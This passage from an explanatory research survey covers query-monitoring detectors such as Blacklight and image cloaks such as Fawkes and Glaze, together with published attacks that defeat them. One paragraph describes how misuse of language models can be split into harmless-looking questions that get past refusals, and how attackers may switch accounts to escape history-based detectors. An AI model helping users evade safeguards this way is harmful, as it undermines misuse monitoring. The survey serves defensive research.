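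False alarms remain a problem for Blacklight. In *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, Lee, Fang and Chang (2026) tested it on 100 harmless sequences of camera stills for each of two datasets, CIFAR10 and ImageNet. With its standard settings, Blacklight flagged all 100 sequences at the CIFAR10 image size and 96 at the ImageNet size. SAND Lab's earlier test on video had produced far fewer false alarms, but it counted individual frames rather than sequences, and many of the stills in the newer test shared the same background. When the researchers tuned Blacklight to avoid these false alarms, it caught only 53 of 100 attacks on CIFAR10 and 41 of 100 on ImageNet.

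Their alternative first finds groups of similar queries, then checks how the classifier's confidence in its original answer changes over time. Each query in an attack depends on earlier answers, so the confidence tends to drift, while successive camera stills shouldn't show this drift. The method caught all 100 attacks on each dataset without flagging any harmless sequences.

Their evidence on adaptive attacks is weaker. They tried two, HopSkipJump and Boundary, and neither succeeded against the first stage of the new detector. But neither succeeded against Blacklight on CIFAR10 either, where Feng and colleagues had broken it with their own version of HopSkipJump in 82% of runs and of Boundary in 98%. The new detector therefore still needs testing against attacks at least that strong.

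Researchers still test new attacks against Blacklight. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) reports that Blacklight detected no runs of a new randomised attack, but at least 95% of the runs of each competing attack. Blacklight remains effective unless attackers design their attack to evade it.

Researchers have also applied the idea of remembering queries to language models, where similarity is less useful. Someone seeking dangerous help can split a task into questions that look harmless and have little in common. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) found that this often worked against models that refused the original question. They report promising results from detectors that consider a user's whole history, but these detectors track people by account, so an attacker may again try to escape by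 switching accounts.

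## Image cloaks: from Fawkes to Glaze, and what critics asked of them

When a company copies people's photos from social media to train a model, those people have no access to the model, so they can't scan it for backdoors, plant trapdoors in it or monitor its queries. But they can use Fawkes to change their photos before posting them.

### Giving a photo someone else's features

In the Fawkes paper, Shan and colleagues illustrate the method with two actors. Fawkes slightly changes photos of Gwyneth Paltrow so that a face recognition model gives them features close to Patrick Dempsey's, though to people they still look like Paltrow. If a company copies the photos and trains its model on them under the label "Paltrow", the model learns to associate her name with the region of feature space near Dempsey. When a street camera later photographs Paltrow, her features fall far from that region,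 and the model identifies her as whoever else is closest. This works even if the model has never been given a photo of Dempsey.

For each photo, x, Fawkes takes a photo of the target person, t, and searches for the cloak, δ, that makes this distance as small as possible:

Dist(Φ(t), Φ(x + δ)), subject to |δ| < ρ

Here |δ| measures how different the cloaked photo looks from the original, using DSSIM, a score meant to reflect what people notice. The lab set the limit on this difference, ρ, at 0.007, which it describes as barely detectable to the naked eye. To choose the target, Fawkes searches a random set of people for the one whose features are least like the user's.

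The user doesn't have the company's model, so Fawkes computes the cloak on a surrogate, a face recognition model the user can get. The lab's first cloaks often lost much of their effect on models they weren't made for. The lab solved this by training the surrogate on adversarial examples, which made it less sensitive to small changes. Cloaks that could still shift a photo's features in this surrogate also shifted them in other models. With these "robust" cloaks, models built on a different feature extractor misidentified the user at least 95% of the time, and models trained from scratch did so every time.

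The lab also tested Fawkes on services from Microsoft, Amazon and the Chinese company Face++. Robust cloaks gave 100% protection on all three, while ordinary cloaks gave 100% on Microsoft's, 34% on Amazon's and none on Face++. The lab used photos of one person, a co-author of the paper, training the services on 50 cloaked photos and testing them on 32 normal ones.

Uncloaked photos were a bigger problem, because protection fell below 39% when more than 15% of a user's photos in the training data were uncloaked. The lab's remedy was a second account that appeared to belong to someone else, with photos altered to have the features of the user's real face. The model then had two names for the same region of feature space. With the second account, protection stayed above 80% even when half of the user's own photos were uncloaked. But the lab assumed that the user knew which feature extractor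 the company used.

The lab also tested cloaks against a company model that was much more robust than the user's surrogate. Protection fell to 64%, and the lab restored it to 100% by making the cloaks more visible. A user could apply stronger cloaks to future photos, but not to those the company already had. The lab acknowledged in its paper that a later workaround might expose previously protected photos. Zhao was more optimistic in the University of Chicago's *UChicago CS Researchers Create New Protection Against Facial Recognition*, where he expected some short-term countermeasures but thought that tools like Fawkes would matter in the long run.

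### Why a cloak has to defeat future models

Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) argued in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* that cloaks would fail in the long run. Their co-authors were Carlini, who had broken the basic trapdoor defence a year earlier, and Florian Tramèr, who had worked with him to break the thirteen defences.

The critics start from the fact that nobody can change a photo after someone else has copied it. Blacklight's owner can replace a secret salt that an attacker has worked out, but a Fawkes user can't replace the cloak on a photo in a company's files. The company chooses how to train its model after collecting the photo, and can choose again whenever a better method appears. It can wait years for one because faces change slowly, and a model trained on photos of someone at 20 can still recognise them at 30. A cloak must therefore defeat every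 model the company might use in that time.

Better cloaks don't solve this problem, because once the company has a model that resists the old cloaks, it can train on the old photos and ignore newer ones. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues therefore rejected the idea of an "arms race" in which each side keeps catching up with the other.

The researchers tested this on FaceScrub, a set of more than 50,000 photos of 530 celebrities. In each run, they treated 70% of one celebrity's photos as "posted" and applied Fawkes to all of these at its strongest setting. They then checked whether a model could recognise that person in the other 30%. They did this for 20 celebrities and averaged the results.

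A company that knows about Fawkes can train a model to resist it right away. The researchers ran the program on other people's photos and trained a model to give the cloaked and original photos similar features. Before this training, error rates were 55–77% for people using either version of Fawkes or a similar tool called LowKey, compared with 8% for unprotected people. Afterward, the error rate for Fawkes users was no higher than for anyone else.

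Waiting for newer face recognition models also worked against Fawkes. The lab released Fawkes in July 2020 and a major update, version 1.0, in April 2021. Version 1.0 gave complete protection against the model it had been designed to fool and also worked on several older ones. But it failed against MagFace, a face recognition model from March 2021, and against a version of CLIP, an OpenAI image model from January 2021, that the researchers had adapted to faces. The original Fawkes did worse, substantially raising the error rate only for the model it had been designed to fool, so newer models don't explain all of its failures.

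Updating didn't protect early users either. When half of a person's photos had the original cloak and half had the new one, the error rate was only 6% for the model that version 1.0 had completely fooled. Even a single uncloaked photo could greatly reduce protection, and most people already had uncloaked photos online.

These tests used aligned photos and one Fawkes user at a time, which may have made recognition easier than in practice. They also can't prove that every future cloak will fail. But users have to decide now whether to trust a cloak for the next decade, and Fawkes stopped working within a year. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues concluded that people needed laws against invasive facial recognition rather than cloaks.

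### From faces to styles

This objection was over a year old when artists approached the lab in September 2022. They worried about fine-tuning, in which someone trains an existing image generator further on a particular artist's work. This took as few as 20 pictures and less than 20 minutes on a cheap graphics card.

In the Glaze paper, Shan and colleagues first tried adapting Fawkes by pulling a picture's features towards those of a random work by another artist. Artists rated the protection successful only 41.0% of the time. A face recognition model's features mainly describe who someone is, but a generator has to rebuild a whole picture from its features, so they also record the objects, their positions and the colours. Pulling a charcoal portrait towards an abstract painting therefore uses much of the visible change allowed on what the picture shows instead of how the artist drew it.

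Glaze avoids this by first making a copy of the portrait in another style. The copy, Ω(x, T), shows the same face in the same place but in the target style, T. Glaze then searches for a cloak that minimises

Dist(Φ(Ω(x, T)), Φ(x + δ)), subject to |δ| < p

This is the Fawkes formula with the restyled copy replacing the other person's photo. The portrait and the copy differ mainly in style, so the cloak mostly changes style.

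Like Fawkes, Glaze uses a surrogate model, usually the feature extractor of Stable Diffusion, a public image generator that most forgers used. It measures visibility with LPIPS, another score of perceived difference, and limits it to 0.05. The lab chose this limit after asking 1,156 artists what they would accept. More than 92% were willing to post pictures with cloaks of that strength, and nearly a third would accept clearly visible ones four times as strong. The Glaze paper draws much less on the lab's earlier defences for model owners than on Fawkes. It cites Neural Cleanse and the trapdoor paper only as examples of outlier detection and doesn't cite *Blacklight*.

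The lab had artists judge the results, since no formula defines an artist's style. They rated Glaze's protection successful 93.3% of the time, compared with 4.6% when the pictures had no cloak. Success was still 87.2% when the artist had cloaked only a quarter of the pictures used for training. Fawkes had been much more vulnerable to uncloaked pictures in the training data.

The paper also tested the kind of training that Radiya-Dixit and colleagues had used against Fawkes. Artists still rated the protection successful at least 88.7% of the time. The lab's explanation is that a classifier must choose one name, so a weakened cloak may not change its answer, but a generator's output varies continuously, so even a small shift can mix an unwanted style into the picture. The training also damaged the generator's pictures, and artists counted a bad imitation as successful protection.

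Pictures still can't be changed once they are posted, and the Glaze paper repeats the Fawkes paper's warning about future countermeasures almost word for word. It adds that forgers can train on work they downloaded before Glaze existed. But styles change more than faces do. More than 81% of the artists said their style had changed over their careers, and half of those were less worried about someone copying an old style. One part of the argument against Fawkes is therefore weaker against Glaze, though the paper notes that established artists' styles are more stable.

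### Outside tests of Glaze

In the three months after Glaze's release in March 2023, several groups tried to defeat it, and the lab found that the two most serious attempts had failed. It also disputed the results of IMPRESS, a method published later that year for removing the cloaks. The lab objected that the IMPRESS researchers had used automated scores instead of human judges and that their method worked poorly on artists who weren't already famous.

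Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) designed the test in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* to answer both objections. Carlini and Tramèr were again co-authors. The team tested Glaze 1.1.1 and two similar tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, on five historical and five contemporary artists. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on 18 protected pictures per artist, with and without countermeasures, and generated new pictures from ten prompts. Paid online workers compared each picture with one from a model trained on the same artist's unprotected work.

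The table shows how often the workers preferred the picture made from protected art, first for quality and then for style. A figure of 50% means the protection made no noticeable difference, and one near 0% means it nearly always spoiled the imitation.

| Tool | No countermeasure | Best single countermeasure | Best of four countermeasures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glaze | 22.2% / 30.8% | 39.4% / 41.6% | 56.6% / 51.2% |
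| Mist | 9.0% / 19.4% | 42.8% / 44.2% | 62.0% / 53.4% |
| Anti-DreamBooth | 11.6% / 21.8% | 45.0% / 44.0% | 56.6% / 52.4% |

Glaze retained only a small part of its effect against the best single countermeasure. The lab had tested a close variant of that countermeasure and reported a protection rate above 85%. The last column favors the forger, who gets four tries at each picture while the model trained on unprotected art gets one. A real forger can also try several methods, but these figures don't mean that protected art produces better imitations.

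The first column is more surprising, because nobody was trying to defeat Glaze. Hönig and colleagues calculated that the Glaze paper's own results implied a figure of at most 10%. They traced the difference to small variations in how the two groups had fine-tuned the generator, and an artist can't control which setup a forger uses. The lab's setup made worse imitations even of unprotected art, possibly because it used an older version of Stable Diffusion than the paper reported.

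Hönig and colleagues found almost no difference between contemporary and historical artists across the three tools. Their detailed figures for Glaze alone slightly support the lab's point about famous artists. With the best single countermeasure, the quality and style figures averaged 38% for contemporary artists and 43% for historical ones. Each group had only five artists, so that gap could easily be chance.

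The workers weren't artists, which the researchers acknowledged as a weakness. Most of the artists they approached were reluctant to join a study that might expose flaws in the tools. The researchers argued that ordinary people's opinions matter because ordinary people buy art. The lab's own survey supports this, since several artists said they could spot an imitation up close but doubted that the public would.

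The lab accepted much of this criticism. According to the University of Chicago's Glaze page, the attack "showed significant results" on version 1.1, and the lab used what it learned to make version 2.1 more resistant. Hönig and colleagues had already tried version 2.0 on one artist's work and found no improvement against their best countermeasure. They pointed out that version 2.1 couldn't protect pictures already online with older cloaks. Artists had downloaded Glaze more than 740,000 times by June 2023, a year before that update.

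*LightShed*, by Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025), presented a later attack that detects protected pictures and removes the protection. According to the University of Cambridge, it detected pictures protected by Nightshade, the lab's later poisoning tool, with 99.98% accuracy. That figure doesn't apply to Glaze, but TU Darmstadt says in *LightShed Presented at USENIX Security ’25* (2025) that both tools offer "only a false sense of protection".

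The Glaze paper had also tested a detector, which did poorly. Fewer than 65% of the pictures it flagged were cloaked, and it found fewer than 53% of the cloaked ones. But that detector was trained only on an artist's original pictures. LightShed was trained on protected examples, as was a detector that Radiya-Dixit and colleagues built for Fawkes, which scored 99.8% on both measures. Training on protected examples is the fairer test, because anyone who can run a free cloaking program can make their own. The Glaze page lists IMPRESS and the 2024 attack as the two known attacks and has no response to LightShed.

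General progress in image models is also making cloaks easier to remove, as Radiya-Dixit and colleagues had predicted for face cloaks. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) describes ordinary image-editing models as a threat to cloaks in general and predicts that the threat will grow as the models improve.

### How good does a cloak have to be?

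Critics also wanted to inspect the code. Fawkes is open source, but the Glaze page says the lab kept Glaze closed "so as to raise the bar for adaptive attacks". The lab shared its fine-tuning script with Hönig and colleagues but could not share Glaze's code, so they tested the released Windows program.

Their success suggests that secrecy did little to stop capable attackers. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues' attack on Fawkes hadn't needed the code either, only the ability to run the program. But closed code did make checking harder, because Hönig and colleagues had to test version 2.0 without knowing its settings. Critics don't always publish everything either. The LightShed team shares its code only on request and for research, although a tool for removing protection is riskier to publish than one for adding it.

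The wider disagreement is about what counts as success. Under the threat model that Hönig and colleagues used in 2024, a defence must be nearly perfect, because the forger fully controls the training and can keep trying new methods. The protection should also work for every artist, while the forger may need to copy only one. The researchers defended this strict standard by arguing that a widely publicised tool should give its users "exceptionally high degrees of confidence".

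The lab set a lower standard for Glaze. On the tool's page, it calls Glaze "not a permanent solution", citing Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, and presents it as a way to make copying harder while artists wait for laws and regulation. By that standard, Glaze may still be useful if some forgers can defeat it but others don't bother. The first column of the table partly supports this. When no countermeasure was used, workers preferred the imitation made from unprotected art about 78% of the time for quality and 69% for style. But the countermeasures that closed most of the gap used widely available tools and needed little skill, so Glaze 1.1.1 made copying only slightly harder for anyone who looked for a way round it.

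A weak cloak can also do harm by persuading people to post work they would otherwise have kept offline, a point Radiya-Dixit and colleagues had already made about Fawkes. In the Glaze survey, more than 95% of artists posted their work online, and 53% of those had removed or reduced it or expected to. Over half of that group thought this would significantly hurt their careers. Artists who have to post anyway give up a little image quality for whatever protection Glaze provides, but those who would have stayed offline could end up worse off, so they need to know how easily someone might remove the cloak. The Glaze page warns that future methods may defeat it, but says that compressing a picture, resizing it or adding noise won't "break Glaze".
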